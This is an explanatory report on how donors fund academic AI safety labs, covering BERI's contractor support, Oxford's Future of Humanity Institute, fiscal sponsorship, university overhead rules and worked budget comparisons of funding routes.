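According to its proposal, BERI needed $241,400 to hire contractors for CHAI over 18 months and $162,490 for its own core operations. The most important contractor would be a machine learning engineer, who would reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. Others would organise events, typeset papers, draw illustrations and resolve software package conflicts. BERI argued that these jobs do little for the career of a young academic, who needs publications, but can help a contractor who wants to work in industry.

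Open Philanthropy said it made the grant because it had the impression that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical or administrative support services. It thought BERI could provide these services to CHAI and might later provide them to other universities.

The Long-Term Future Fund had earlier given much the same reason for a grant of $14,838. In the fund's *March 2017*, its manager explains hoping that BERI could give researchers "swifter, more agile support" than a university could. Critch had asked for $50,000, but the grant was all the money the fund had.

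### Was avoiding overhead a motive?

None of these explanations mentions university overhead. BERI's proposal promised "very little bureaucratic overhead", but this referred to how quickly BERI could try out contractors, not to an indirect cost rate. The 2023 call is also about what universities make difficult rather than what they charge.

The 2017 budget makes a cost-saving motive look even less likely. BERI's core operations were budgeted at 67% of the amount for CHAI's contractors, above Berkeley's current overhead rate of 60.5%. If Berkeley had hired the same contractors under a 10% cap, the overhead would have been about $24,000. The comparison is rough, because BERI's core staff were also setting up a new organisation and looking for other groups to help, but Open Philanthropy was clearly not buying the cheapest administration available.

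Two later awards also suggest that avoiding university fees was not the main reason for using BERI. Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 to BERI for Berkeley's InterACT lab, which Anca Dragan led and which studies how AI systems can work with and around people. It also recommended a $775,000 gift to the university for the same lab. Berkeley's 10.5% fee on research gifts would take $81,375 from the larger sum, while sending the smaller sum through BERI would have avoided only $6,237. A funder intent on avoiding the fee would have tried to send more of the money through BERI, although BERI could not easily have paid for everything in the lab's budget.

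Other donors may have cared more about overhead. Without an overhead cap that Berkeley accepts, a donor pays $80,250 at the full rate for a $50,000 contractor hired through the university. That is a good reason to use BERI, even if donors don't state it. But the published evidence supports speed and flexibility as the motive, and lower overhead as a welcome side effect.

### Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute

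The most detailed account of a university struggling to spend AI safety money is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of an Oxford institute by one of its longest-serving researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy and became an early centre for academic work on existential risk and AI safety.

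FHI once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into its account within the faculty, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. One of its administrators started using "the Oxford" as a joke unit of work, equal to reading and writing 308 emails.

The larger failure involved a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018. It was the largest donation in the faculty's history at that time, but FHI never spent a large part of it. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and then its freeze on hiring and fundraising from 2020. FHI's AI governance team, its largest, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

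Ordinary hiring rules also made it nearly impossible for FHI to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. Because FHI could almost never dismiss anyone, it tested new researchers on two- or three-year contracts and extended perhaps 30% of them. BERI, by comparison, planned to try out contractors for about two months, and its first budget allowed for several trials per role.

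Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty might explain the freeze differently. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty, misjudged several of its messages to the rest of the university, and handled its growth to about 40 staff badly. One institute's dispute with one faculty is weak evidence about universities in general, but it shows that a university may be unable to spend a grant even if it accepts all the funder's terms on overhead.

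FHI's case also shows how little an outside charity can do about the worst of these problems. In 2017 BERI expected to support FHI, and FHI's director of research wrote in favour of the idea. A charity can book travel for an institute or pay a contractor to help it, but it can't lift a freeze on university posts. FHI's governance team got around the freeze by leaving the university.

### What BERI's users reported

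In January 2022, BERI asked 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, how much its help had mattered. BERI favoured people it had helped recently, 47 of them in 2021, and added some who had worked with it especially closely before then. Twenty-eight replied, all anonymously.

On average, respondents thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it. They thought another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time and effort. Only one of the 23 people who answered a question about harm reported any, saying that BERI had made 20% of their projects slower or more difficult.

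These numbers are encouraging, but the survey is weak evidence. BERI ran it and chose whom to ask, and people who had found BERI useless were probably less likely to be on the list or to reply. There was no comparison group of similar labs, so respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI's help. They also had some reason to rate BERI generously, since it was a free service they hoped to keep.

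The average also weights each respondent equally, even though some had many more projects than others. A "project" could presumably be a whole new organisation or a single purchase. If all 30 people who did not reply would have answered 0% to the first question, the 35% would fall to about 17%. That assumption is deliberately harsh, and even 17% would be a respectable result for fairly cheap administrative help.

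In the published comments, several respondents praised BERI's speed and flexibility, one mentioned how little administrative time it required, and none mentioned overhead. One complaint was that a researcher who left their organisation no longer qualified for BERI's support and had to move operations elsewhere.

### Later grants

CHAI has remained a major beneficiary. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $250,000 in January 2019 for machine learning engineers. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists a further $705,000 that November, partly for machine learning researchers whom BERI hired. Open Philanthropy later recommended $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns, and an update in May 2025 raised the figure to $1.05 million. With the first grant, these awards total about $2.4 million, excluding another in February 2022.

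Grants for other named groups have mostly been much smaller. The table includes the enlarged internship grant for comparison.

| Group | What the money supports | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | Interns' stipends, software and computing | $1,050,000 over two years | Longterm Wiki |
| Professor David Krueger | Collaboration with BERI | $140,050 | Open Philanthropy |
| InterACT lab, Berkeley | The lab's work | $59,400 | Open Philanthropy |
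| Professor Samuel Bowman, New York University | Dataset and methods for aligning language models | $40,000 over three years | Good Ventures |
| Anca Dragan's group, Berkeley | Retreat to discuss AI risk | $35,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Research activities | $35,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | The group's work | $30,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |

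A university award this small might be more trouble than it is worth. The $30,000 for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group comes to $10,000 a year. If MIT had received the money under a 10% cap, and all the direct costs were eligible for overhead, it would have had to find about $14,200 to cover the rest of its usual overhead charge, and the department head would have had to approve the request. Paying BERI instead leaves MIT with no shortfall to cover, though Open Philanthropy gives no sign that this influenced its choice.

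Some grants through BERI are more than small top-ups. Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 for work on risk management frameworks and AI standards, and a separate grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related research.

### BERI's size and funders

BERI now reports more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017 and more than 150 collaborations, though elsewhere the same home page gives the number of groups and projects as over 115. BERI reported over $1 million of support for university groups by 2020, over $4 million by 2022 and over $6 million by 2023. Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts BERI's total expenses at $6.95 million for 2023 alone, and the programmes it lists include MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. Much of the $33 million must therefore have gone to projects like MATS rather than to university groups. BERI had 37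 university collaborations when it published its goals for 2024.

Jaan Tallinn was BERI's largest named donor in the early years. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* credits him with over $7 million of the roughly $17 million that BERI had received by July 2022, compared with over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Some of his money was for particular collaborations. For example, Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists $333,000 from him in 2021 for work with a Stanford initiative on existential risk.

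For later years the original donors are harder to identify. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI from tax filings for 2020 to 2024, of which $12.9 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation distributes other people's money, including some of Coefficient Giving's and many donor-advised funds, so its name reveals little about who chose to fund BERI. According to BERI's *Transparency*, the charity names donors only with their permission, but it publishes its tax filings, and its audited accounts for 2020 to 2023 are also available.

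BERI passes on very little of this money as grants. According to Grantable, it made two grants in 2023, worth $66,000 in total. That fits its model of spending money on a group's behalf instead of sending it to the university.

### What the charity can't easily buy

A charity can hire an engineer for a lab, but the largest items in an academic group's budget usually involve the university. A PhD student's tuition is the clearest example, because the university would receive the money even if BERI paid the bill. Students who work as research assistants are also normally on the university's payroll.

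The professor's regular salary is equally hard to move to BERI, because the university employs the professor and decides how much they teach. BERI could perhaps pay the professor for some consulting, within the university's limits on outside work, but it couldn't release them from teaching a course. It also can't assign the group another room on campus, though it could rent one nearby.

For the Berkeley theory group with $400,000 of direct costs, this leaves travel, events, computing and contract staff as the expenses best suited to BERI. A postdoc is a borderline case. BERI has hired researchers to work with CHAI, but a researcher on its payroll does not automatically get a university appointment, library access or an account on the computing cluster. Those may matter much more to someone who wants an academic career than to an engineer on a six-month contract.

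The professor also has to check the university's rules before a charity takes over work that was part of a research proposal, since many universities require professors to submit outside awards through the research office.

### The costs that remain with the university

Suppose BERI pays an engineer $100,000 to work in CHAI's office. BERI handles the payroll and contract, so the university avoids some of the administration that overhead normally covers. But the engineer still uses the building and its network. Imperial College London's *Why Indirect Costs on Research Grants are Essential for Universities* makes the general case for charging such costs to research grants.

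The facilities part of Berkeley's rate is at least 34.5%, or $34,500 on $100,000 of eligible spending. The university does not receive this money for BERI's engineer. One more desk probably costs the university much less than that, because the rate is an average that includes laboratories, and the building would be there anyway. If the engineer works from home, the university pays almost nothing. But if a group fills a whole corridor with charity-funded staff, its department might reasonably ask for rent.

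The university also keeps some administrative work. Its staff may have to arrange building access for visitors, check their data security, or review an experiment with human volunteers. BERI's compliance team can help with the paperwork, but it can't approve the experiment on the university's behalf.

### Donated computing

A donor can also support a lab by giving it computing instead of money, for instance by paying a cloud provider directly and letting the researchers use the account. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that BERI set up a computing grants programme in 2017, and the current internship grant pays for interns' computing at CHAI. There is little public information on how much computing academic safety groups receive this way.

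Paying a cloud provider directly can save a donor a lot, because universities charge overhead on rented computing. On a $100,000 cloud bill, Berkeley charges $60,500 of overhead at its full rate, or $10,000 under Coefficient Giving's cap. A donor who pays the provider avoids either charge because the university receives no award. Donating servers saves less, because the negotiated rate already excludes expensive equipment, though some caps and gift fees still cover it. Servers on campus also need power, cooling and maintenance, which the university must keep paying for if the donor gives only the machines.

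Computing credits are a poor substitute for cash if a group needs little computing. A theory group that spends $5,000 a year on cloud services gains little from $100,000 of credits, and it can't use them to pay a postdoc. For a group that trains or tests large models, credits may be nearly as good as money, provided they work with the models it wants to study. Credits from an AI developer may cover only that developer's products.

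## Fiscal sponsors and subgrants

BERI decides what to buy for a lab and pays from its own budget, whereas a fiscal sponsor takes on a whole project. The sponsor legally receives the project's grants, while someone else raises the money and leads the work. The sponsor can pay the project's staff and bills itself or pass money to another organisation, such as a university.

An academic is most likely to need this route when a project lies partly outside any university. For example, an independent researcher might lead the project while a campus lab runs some of the experiments, or the lab might be abroad and the donor able to give only to a US charity.

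### Two forms of sponsorship

In comprehensive sponsorship, which practitioners call Model A, the project becomes part of the charity. Ashgro, a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects, generally works this way and hires the project lead as an employee. Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety research and hosts outside teams, describes a similar arrangement in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Convergence holds the grants, pays the team, keeps the books and files the tax returns, while the team does the research, finds the funding and recruits its own members.

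The sponsor in Model A owns the project in a fairly strong sense. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent*, the project's leader should manage it or raise money for it only as the sponsor's authorised agent. The sponsorship agreement may give the leader's side a right to leave with the project's assets and liabilities. At Superbloom (2026), another US sponsor, intellectual property that a Model A project creates belongs to the sponsor unless a written agreement provides otherwise. A researcher who builds a testing tool on those terms and then takes a university job could have to leave the tool with the sponsor.

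In Model C, the sponsor receives money earmarked for a separate group and regrants it. That group normally employs its own staff and carries its own liabilities. Educopia offers both forms to library and publishing projects, and its *Fiscal Sponsorship* calls Model C a pre-approved grant relationship.

A university lab belongs to its university, so it can't become part of an outside charity. A sponsor therefore has to fund the lab through a grant to the university, even if the rest of the project is part of the sponsor under Model A.

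### Why the sponsor must keep control

A gift to a sponsor is tax-deductible because the sponsor is a charity. If the sponsor had to forward the money to whomever the donor named, ineligible people and companies could receive deductible gifts through it. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) therefore attaches conditions when a charity funds organisations that are not charities. The charity in that ruling limited its payments to specific projects that furthered its own purposes, kept control and discretion over the use of the money, and kept records showing that the recipients used it for charitable purposes.

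For a regranting sponsor, this means assessing the project before accepting money for it, signing a grant agreement, and remaining free to stop paying if the recipient misuses the funds. *Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), by the law firm Adler & Colvin, calls these formalities "cumbersome but essential". Without them, the sponsor may become a mere conduit. Its donors could then lose their deductions, and a private foundation's grant could be treated as not having gone to a public charity.

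The sponsor can also lose its tax exemption. In *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017), the IRS revoked the exemption of a charity that had sponsored many projects. The charity often lacked control over the money and could not show that its cash payments had served only charitable purposes.

The danger is smaller when the final recipient is a US university, which can receive deductible gifts directly. The 1968 ruling cites an earlier one that lets a charity support other exempt charities. A foreign university is a harder case because a US donor often can't deduct a direct gift to it and may be using the sponsor for that reason. Convergence Analysis lists a research partnership with a team in Oxford among its past and present sponsorships. A US donor could give to the sponsor to support such a team, but the sponsor would have to decide for itself to fund the work.

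### What sponsors charge

Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of what a project spends. Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of what a project receives, depending on the project's size, number of employees and complexity. If a project eventually spends everything left after the fee, Ashgro's range is equivalent to 5.3% to 11.1% of spending.

Most sponsors seem to charge more than that. OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers* takes its US averages from a national survey of the field. Educopia's fees apply to projects that join after June 2026.

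| Sponsor | Published fee | Fee per $100 the project spends |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $7.00 |
| Ashgro | 5% to 10% of revenue | $5.26 to $11.11 |
| Educopia, Model A | 15% of revenue | $17.65 |
| Educopia, Model C | 10% of revenue | $11.11 |
| US average, Model A | 12% of revenue | $13.64 |
| US average, Model C | 7% of revenue | $7.53 |

The fee base also matters when a project ends early. Suppose a project receives $300,000, spends $100,000 and then moves to a university. A sponsor that charges 10% of revenue keeps $30,000 unless its agreement provides for a refund, while one that charges 7% of spending keeps $7,000.

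Small projects have fewer sponsors to choose from. Convergence Analysis requires annual spending of at least $100,000, and Educopia currently accepts projects with annual revenue of $150,000 or more, but Ashgro considers individual researchers with a single grant. The research nonprofit Rethink Priorities also sponsors projects. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, written by one of its staff, describes the work of the team that runs this sponsorship.

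### Passing money to a university

If a charity leads a project on monitoring AI agents and wants a Berkeley lab to run the experiments, it first needs an agreement with the university. UC Santa Cruz's *Subawards Policy*, written for money that leaves the campus, usually treats a partnership as a subgrant when the partner does a significant part of the work and makes its own decisions about it. A charity leading a project can sensibly use the same test. The Berkeley lab would get a subgrant if it designed and ran the experiments, but would be closer to a supplier if it only labeled 500 transcripts to the charity's instructions.

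The university then has to classify the money as a gift or a sponsored award, applying its usual tests to the charity's letter. The research office treats the charity as the sponsor, whoever first gave the money. The University of California Office of the President includes foundations and charitable organisations in its definition of sponsors, and UCLA also includes other University of California campuses. If the charity has promised its own funder milestones and the return of unspent money, it will probably have to ask the same of the university, which makes the money unlikely to count as a gift.

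On a sponsored award, Berkeley would start from an overhead rate of 60.5%. The original funder may have a published cap, but the research office is dealing with a charity that may have none. The charity should attach the funder's policy to the proposal, along with the funder's written confirmation that it covers subgrants, and ask whether the university will accept the policy.

Fees charged in sequence compound. If the sponsor charges a fraction *f* of spending and the university charges a fraction *u* of direct costs, the effective overhead is

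(1 + *f*)(1 + *u*) − 1.

A 7% sponsor fee and a 10% university cap combine to an effective overhead of 17.7%, so a $100,000 donation leaves $84,962 for research. The same donation made directly to the university under that cap would leave $90,909. With the 7% fee and Berkeley's full rate, the effective overhead is 71.7% and the lab gets $58,229. A sponsor is therefore an expensive way to reach a university that already accepts the donor's cap, and using one does not by itself lower the university's rate.

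The original funder may not allow both the sponsor's fee and the university's overhead. Schmidt Sciences applies its 10% limit on indirect costs to "the entire project". If a sponsor's fee counts as an indirect cost, a fee of 7% of the amount passed to the university uses $65,421 of the $100,000 permitted on a $1 million award. The university could then charge only $34,579, or about 3.8% of direct costs.

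Coefficient Giving bars the main grantee from charging indirect costs on money it passes on. This rule comes directly after the limit for universities but refers to "the primary grantee", so charities should assume it may apply to them too. Suppose a charity receives $1 million, passes $800,000 to universities and keeps $200,000 for its own work. At the 15% of direct costs that Coefficient Giving typically allows nonprofits, it could take $26,087 in overhead on its own part, compared with $130,435 if it could charge on the whole grant. A standard 7% sponsorship fee on the whole grant would come to $65,421 and break the rule.

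The charity still has to pay someone to write the agreements and check the universities' reports. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as general expenses that the organisation does not assign to a specific project. A charity could therefore budget the hours its grants manager spends on these subgrants as a direct cost, provided it discloses them and the funder agrees. Charging a flat percentage instead would be much harder to defend.

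### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest public example of an intermediary paying academic safety labs. It awards competitive grants from pooled money instead of sponsoring projects. AI companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, contributed more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the fund independently at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

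In December 2025 the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Four were universities: Caltech, Toronto, Morgan State and Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The Illinois group is studying the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. The announcement does not give the overhead each university charged.

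Universities handled the fund much like any other outside funder. UC Santa Cruz (2024) told interested professors to contact its foundation relations office and file an intake form before the campus's internal deadline. The intermediary may also have helped reduce overhead, because UC and Stanford are reluctant to lower their rates for companies. A professor with a grant from a nonprofit fund can name a nonprofit sponsor in a waiver request, although a research office could still ask where the money came from.

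The arrangement was also meant to protect researchers from pressure. In its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund (2024) described itself as independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal.

### The duty to route awards through the university

A professor's own employment is the main obstacle to having a sponsor receive the grant and pay the bills without involving the university. The University of California's *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants and Contracts* (1994) covers every employee who gets any part of their salary through the university, or whose activities use any of its resources or facilities. These employees must submit proposals for outside support through the campus grants office, and the award must go to the university.

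The rule does allow joint projects. The university can lead or receive a subgrant, but its award must include all the resources needed for the part of the work that its employees direct. UC says the rule is needed, among other things, to protect human subjects, manage conflicts of interest, settle intellectual property and recover direct and indirect costs, so saving overhead is a poor reason to ask for an exception.

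Chancellors can grant exceptions in unusual circumstances. At UC San Diego (2026), the professor must list each outside proposal, explain how it benefits the university, and show how they will keep the outside work separate from their campus duties. The department chair or dean must approve the request before the vice chancellor for research decides. The professor must apply before submitting the outside proposal, because the campus does not review requests retroactively. UC San Diego's *Exceptions to Conduct Research Outside the University FAQs* (2025) treats anyone included in a proposal or award as conducting research. However, a person needs no exception if a company lists them only to describe their role there and they do no work on the project.

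Pollack (2017), in *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants & Contracts*, told UCLA staff that professors usually had to reduce their university work to lead an outside grant. They could not use university resources without a contract and payment. Most requests for exceptions came from people applying to federal small-business programmes, for which universities are ineligible. A professor who wants to send an ordinary alignment grant through a sponsor lacks that justification, since the university could receive the grant itself. UCLA typically considered postdocs only near the end of their appointments, and researchers on H-1B work visas could not get exceptions.

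The table applies UC's rule to some arrangements that a safety funder might propose.

| Arrangement | Likely position at UC |
|---|---|
| A charity leads the project and subgrants the professor's part to UC | Complies |
| A charity's staff do separate work off campus, and no UC employee is in the proposal | Outside the rule |
| A professor reduces their UC appointment and works at the charity with an approved exception | Complies |
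| UC has an award for the project, and a charity separately pays staff whom the professor directs on it | Doubtful, because UC's award should include those resources |
| A sponsor receives the professor's grant, and the professor does the work in a campus office without an exception | Breaks the rule |

The last arrangement looks most like evasion. The professor wrote the proposal and will do the work with the university's students and space, so the sponsor adds little except a way around the overhead. The conflict is more obvious under Model A, because the sponsor would normally hire the professor as project lead. At UC San Diego, outside employment needs prior approval and counts towards a professor's annual limit of 39 or 48 days of outside professional work.

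### Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation

Philanthropic money can also pass through a government agency that pays the full negotiated overhead rate. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and NSF regranted the money to researchers. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million per project.

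The call set no limit on indirect costs. The National Science Foundation's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* for that period required applicants to use their negotiated rate unless a call provided otherwise. NSF treated a lower rate as cost sharing, a contribution by the university to the project. This call prohibited voluntary contributions, so a Berkeley professor could not have offered 10% even with the campus's permission.

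Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay overhead at several times its usual cap. At Berkeley's current rate, if overhead is charged on all direct costs, $5 million covers about $3.12 million of research. Under a 10% cap it would cover $4.55 million, or $1.43 million more. The universities' actual rates and exclusions varied, so the real gap was probably somewhat smaller.

In exchange, Open Philanthropy got a federal programme on AI safety and NSF's peer review. If its $5 million was part of the $20 million, NSF planned to contribute $3 for every $1 from Open Philanthropy. How good a bargain this was depends on what NSF would otherwise have funded and how much Open Philanthropy valued the projects NSF chose. NSF made all the award decisions, though Open Philanthropy could observe the reviews and read the project reports. Open Philanthropy's employees could not take part in any proposal.

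*NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 projects, two of them involving Berkeley. A Harvard project sought mathematical assurances that generative AI systems would behave as intended. Others dealt with power systems and self-driving vehicles, which a funder worried mainly about advanced AI might not have picked.

### When an intermediary fails

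An intermediary that closes in an orderly way may do little harm. The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. The fund announced its next grantees that December, nearly 11 months after the January deadline that UC Santa Cruz had advertised, though the Forum does not attribute the wait to the handover. The handover also put an industry body founded by four AI companies in charge of a fund that had begun with an independent administrator. A lab that tests those companies' models might care more about this change of control than about the delay.

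A fiscal sponsor's insolvency is much worse, because the groups it sponsors can lose their money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, a Philadelphia charity that sponsored community groups, had for years used one group's money to pay for another. An adviser who helped it wind down said it never put the borrowed money back. Its new chief executive blamed a management lapse and denied any embezzlement. The advisers recommended a relief fund through which donors would cover some or all of each group's loss, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

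This kind of borrowing is a known danger of sponsorship. California alleged in a complaint that the sponsor ZeroDivide had misappropriated about $530,000 meant for a single journalism project, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *State Punishes Grant Maker That Misused More Than $600,000*. *Fiscal Sponsorship*, by the lawyer Takagi (2025), lists spending project funds on the sponsor's own operations first among ways to ruin a sponsor. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Stipulated Judgment Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations* also warns about grants that pay in arrears, because the sponsor has to pay a project's bills before the funder reimburses it.

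A sponsor can also lose money when a donor goes bankrupt. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate tried to recover charitable gifts. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several effective altruism organisations, announced in December 2023 that it had agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Projects inside one sponsor share a legal entity, so a claim arising from one project's donor can affect the others. A university lab with a subgrant from such a sponsor would want to know whether the sponsor could ask for the money back.

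Even the size of a loss can be uncertain. In the Philadelphia case, WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'* reported that a campaign by the affected groups counted 62 organisations with losses of $719,812, while a financial review found 24 active clients with losses of $426,081. When the International Humanities Center, a Californian sponsor, closed around the start of 2012, its projects got inconsistent explanations of where their money had gone and, Nonprofit Quarterly reported, asked public authorities to find out.

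Ashgro gives project leaders an online portal that shows how much funding they have left, and Convergence Analysis sends regular cash reports. These help leaders plan, but a project's balance is only an entry in the sponsor's books. A funder needs audited accounts to learn whether the sponsor has enough cash to cover all its projects' balances. A funder can also pay a large grant in instalments, so that the sponsor never holds more than a few months of a lab's funding.

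## Comparing the routes on one budget

If a donor sets aside $1.1 million for an alignment group at Berkeley, the group could have between $685,000 and $1,028,000 to spend on research, depending on the route. The comparison starts with a budget of salaries, travel and rented computing, all eligible for overhead. Berkeley's overhead rate for research is still 60.5% under the agreement of April 2024, according to *Contracts & Grants*, a staff page from the Lawrence Hall of Science, Berkeley's public science centre.

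### When every cost is eligible

On a sponsored award at the full negotiated rate, each dollar of research costs the donor $1.605, so a $1,100,000 budget gives the group $685,358. If Berkeley accepts an overhead cap of 10% of direct costs, each dollar of research costs $1.10 and the group gets $1,000,000.

On a research gift, Berkeley deducts 10.5% from the whole sum, which is $115,500, and the group gets $984,500.

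A fiscal sponsor that charges 7% of spending can spend $1,100,000 / 1.07, or $1,028,037, on the group's behalf. If the sponsor instead passes that money to Berkeley, the university also takes a share. A subgrant under a 10% cap leaves $1,028,037 / 1.10, or $934,579. A research gift from the sponsor leaves 89.5% of $1,028,037, or $920,093.

| Route | Sponsor's fee | University's charge | Left for research | Effective overhead |
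|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor spends the money | $71,963 | None | $1,028,037 | 7.0% |
| Grant with a 10% cap | None | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10.0% |
| Research gift | None | $115,500 | $984,500 | 11.7% |
| Sponsor, then capped subgrant | $71,963 | $93,458 | $934,579 | 17.7% |
| Sponsor, then research gift | $71,963 | $107,944 | $920,093 | 19.6% |
| Grant at the full rate | None | $414,642 | $685,358 | 60.5% |

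Avoiding the full overhead rate is worth about $300,000 or more to a donor who pays the university directly. The choice among the top three routes matters much less, since they are within $44,000 of each other.

Open Philanthropy seems to have cared little whether it used a gift or a capped grant. Besides the $775,000 gift to Berkeley's InterACT lab, it recommended a $739,866 gift for Professor Koushik Sen's team to develop a software engineering benchmark. If Berkeley charged its standard fee on both, the two groups had about $21,000 less for research than under Open Philanthropy's 10% cap.

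Both routes through a sponsor would break Coefficient Giving's rule against charging indirect costs on subgrants. To comply, the sponsor would have to pass on the full $1.1 million. Berkeley could then spend $1,000,000 on research, the same as with a direct grant, but the sponsor would lose its $71,963 fee and need another way to pay for its work.

The sponsor's first place in the table is also fragile, because people on its payroll may need an office. It beats the capped grant by $28,037, but if a desk rents for $600 a month, four desks would cost $28,800 a year.

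A donor could split the money, sending $800,000 to Berkeley under a 10% cap and $300,000 to a sponsor that hires contractors. That would leave $727,273 plus $280,374, or $1,007,647, which is only $7,647 more than a single capped grant. The split makes sense if the group needs contractors quickly, but the overhead savings alone hardly justify it. If Berkeley were charging its full rate, the split would save $93,458, though the university might object if the professor directed the contractors on the same project.

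The full-rate figure also assumes the group works on campus. UCLA's off-campus rate is 26%, so a project housed in someone else's building would have $873,016 for research. UCLA allows both rates on one project only if salaries for its employees exceed $250,000 and each rate applies to at least a quarter of the total costs.

### A budget heavy in tuition and servers

Suppose instead that the Berkeley group needs $250,000 for PhD students' tuition and $500,000 for servers that each cost enough to count as equipment. The negotiated overhead rate doesn't apply to tuition or equipment. On a grant at the full rate, the remaining $350,000 has to cover salaries, all other research costs and the overhead on them, so the group can spend $350,000 / 1.605, or $218,069, on the costs themselves.

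The other routes charge the same percentages as before, whatever the group buys. The table shows what each one leaves after tuition and servers.

| Route | Left for salaries and other costs | Effective overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Donated servers and a $600,000 research gift | $287,000 | 6.1% |
| Sponsor spends the money | $278,037 | 7.0% |
| Grant with a 10% cap | $250,000 | 10.0% |
| Research gift | $234,500 | 11.7% |
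| Grant at the full rate | $218,069 | 13.6% |
| Sponsor, then capped subgrant | $184,579 | 17.7% |
| Sponsor, then research gift | $170,093 | 19.6% |

A grant at the full rate now leaves more money than either route through a sponsor, and only $31,931 less than a capped grant. If tuition and servers came to more than about $794,000, the full rate would also cost less than a research gift. Above about $835,000, it would cost less than the 10% cap, because the cap's base includes tuition and equipment. A donor with such a budget should calculate both charges before asking for a waiver.

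The first row depends on how Berkeley treats donated equipment. UC Berkeley does not charge its 5% fee on gifts of physical property, and it defines research gifts as funds, so donated servers would probably be exempt from the 10.5% fee too. But the policy does not say this directly, so the donor should ask.

At the full rate, renting the same $500,000 of computing would cost much more than buying it, because the university would charge $302,500 of overhead on the cloud bill. The group would have only $29,595 left for salaries and other costs after tuition and computing. Under the 10% cap, renting and buying cost the same.

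A donor who offers to pay "the federal rate" also needs to adopt the federal base. The University of California's *Calculating Indirect Cost Recovery* warns that non-federal sponsors that exclude some costs from the base typically exclude different costs than the university does. If the donor excluded the servers but not the tuition, the money left for salaries and other costs would fall from $218,069 to $123,832.

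### A small award

Now suppose the award is only $60,000, perhaps to pay a contractor for several months. Open Philanthropy made a grant of about this size, $59,400, to BERI for the InterACT lab.

This award is below the minimums at Convergence Analysis and Educopia, so the table uses Ashgro's fee of 5% to 10% of revenue.

| Route | Left for research | Effective overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro spends the money | $54,000 to $57,000 | 5.3% to 11.1% |
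| Grant with a 10% cap | $54,545 | 10.0% |
| Research gift | $53,700 | 11.7% |
| Ashgro, then capped subgrant | $49,091 to $51,818 | 15.8% to 22.2% |
| Ashgro, then research gift | $48,330 to $51,015 | 17.6% to 24.1% |
| Grant at the full rate | $37,383 | 60.5% |

The capped grant beats the research gift by $845. If an hour of the professor's or an administrator's time is worth $100, the grant loses that advantage once it takes eight and a half hours more to arrange than the gift. On the $1.1 million budget, the advantage is $15,500, or 155 hours of that time. Asking for a waiver is still worthwhile if the alternative is the full rate, because a waiver saves about $17,200 even on the smaller award.

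Every route involves some paperwork. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $2,000, which is more than 3% of a $60,000 award but less than 0.2% of a $1.1 million one.

A gift may also be too small for its own fund. UC Berkeley's *Gift Fund Minima* sets minimum sizes for gift funds, and the fundraising office decides case by case whether to make exceptions for money the group will spend now. The professor could ask whether an existing fund with the same purpose can take the gift. Open Philanthropy has recommended a small gift to the campus, $26,000 for a workshop on AI alignment and social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences.

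BERI might be the simplest way for a group it already supports to pay a contractor, but it can't go in the table because it has no published fee.

### What the percentages leave out

Nonprofits usually get paid sooner. Coefficient Giving reports that in 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities outside the US. The investigation before approval usually takes one to three months, so the extra four weeks for a US university matter more for a workshop with a fixed date than for a two-year project.

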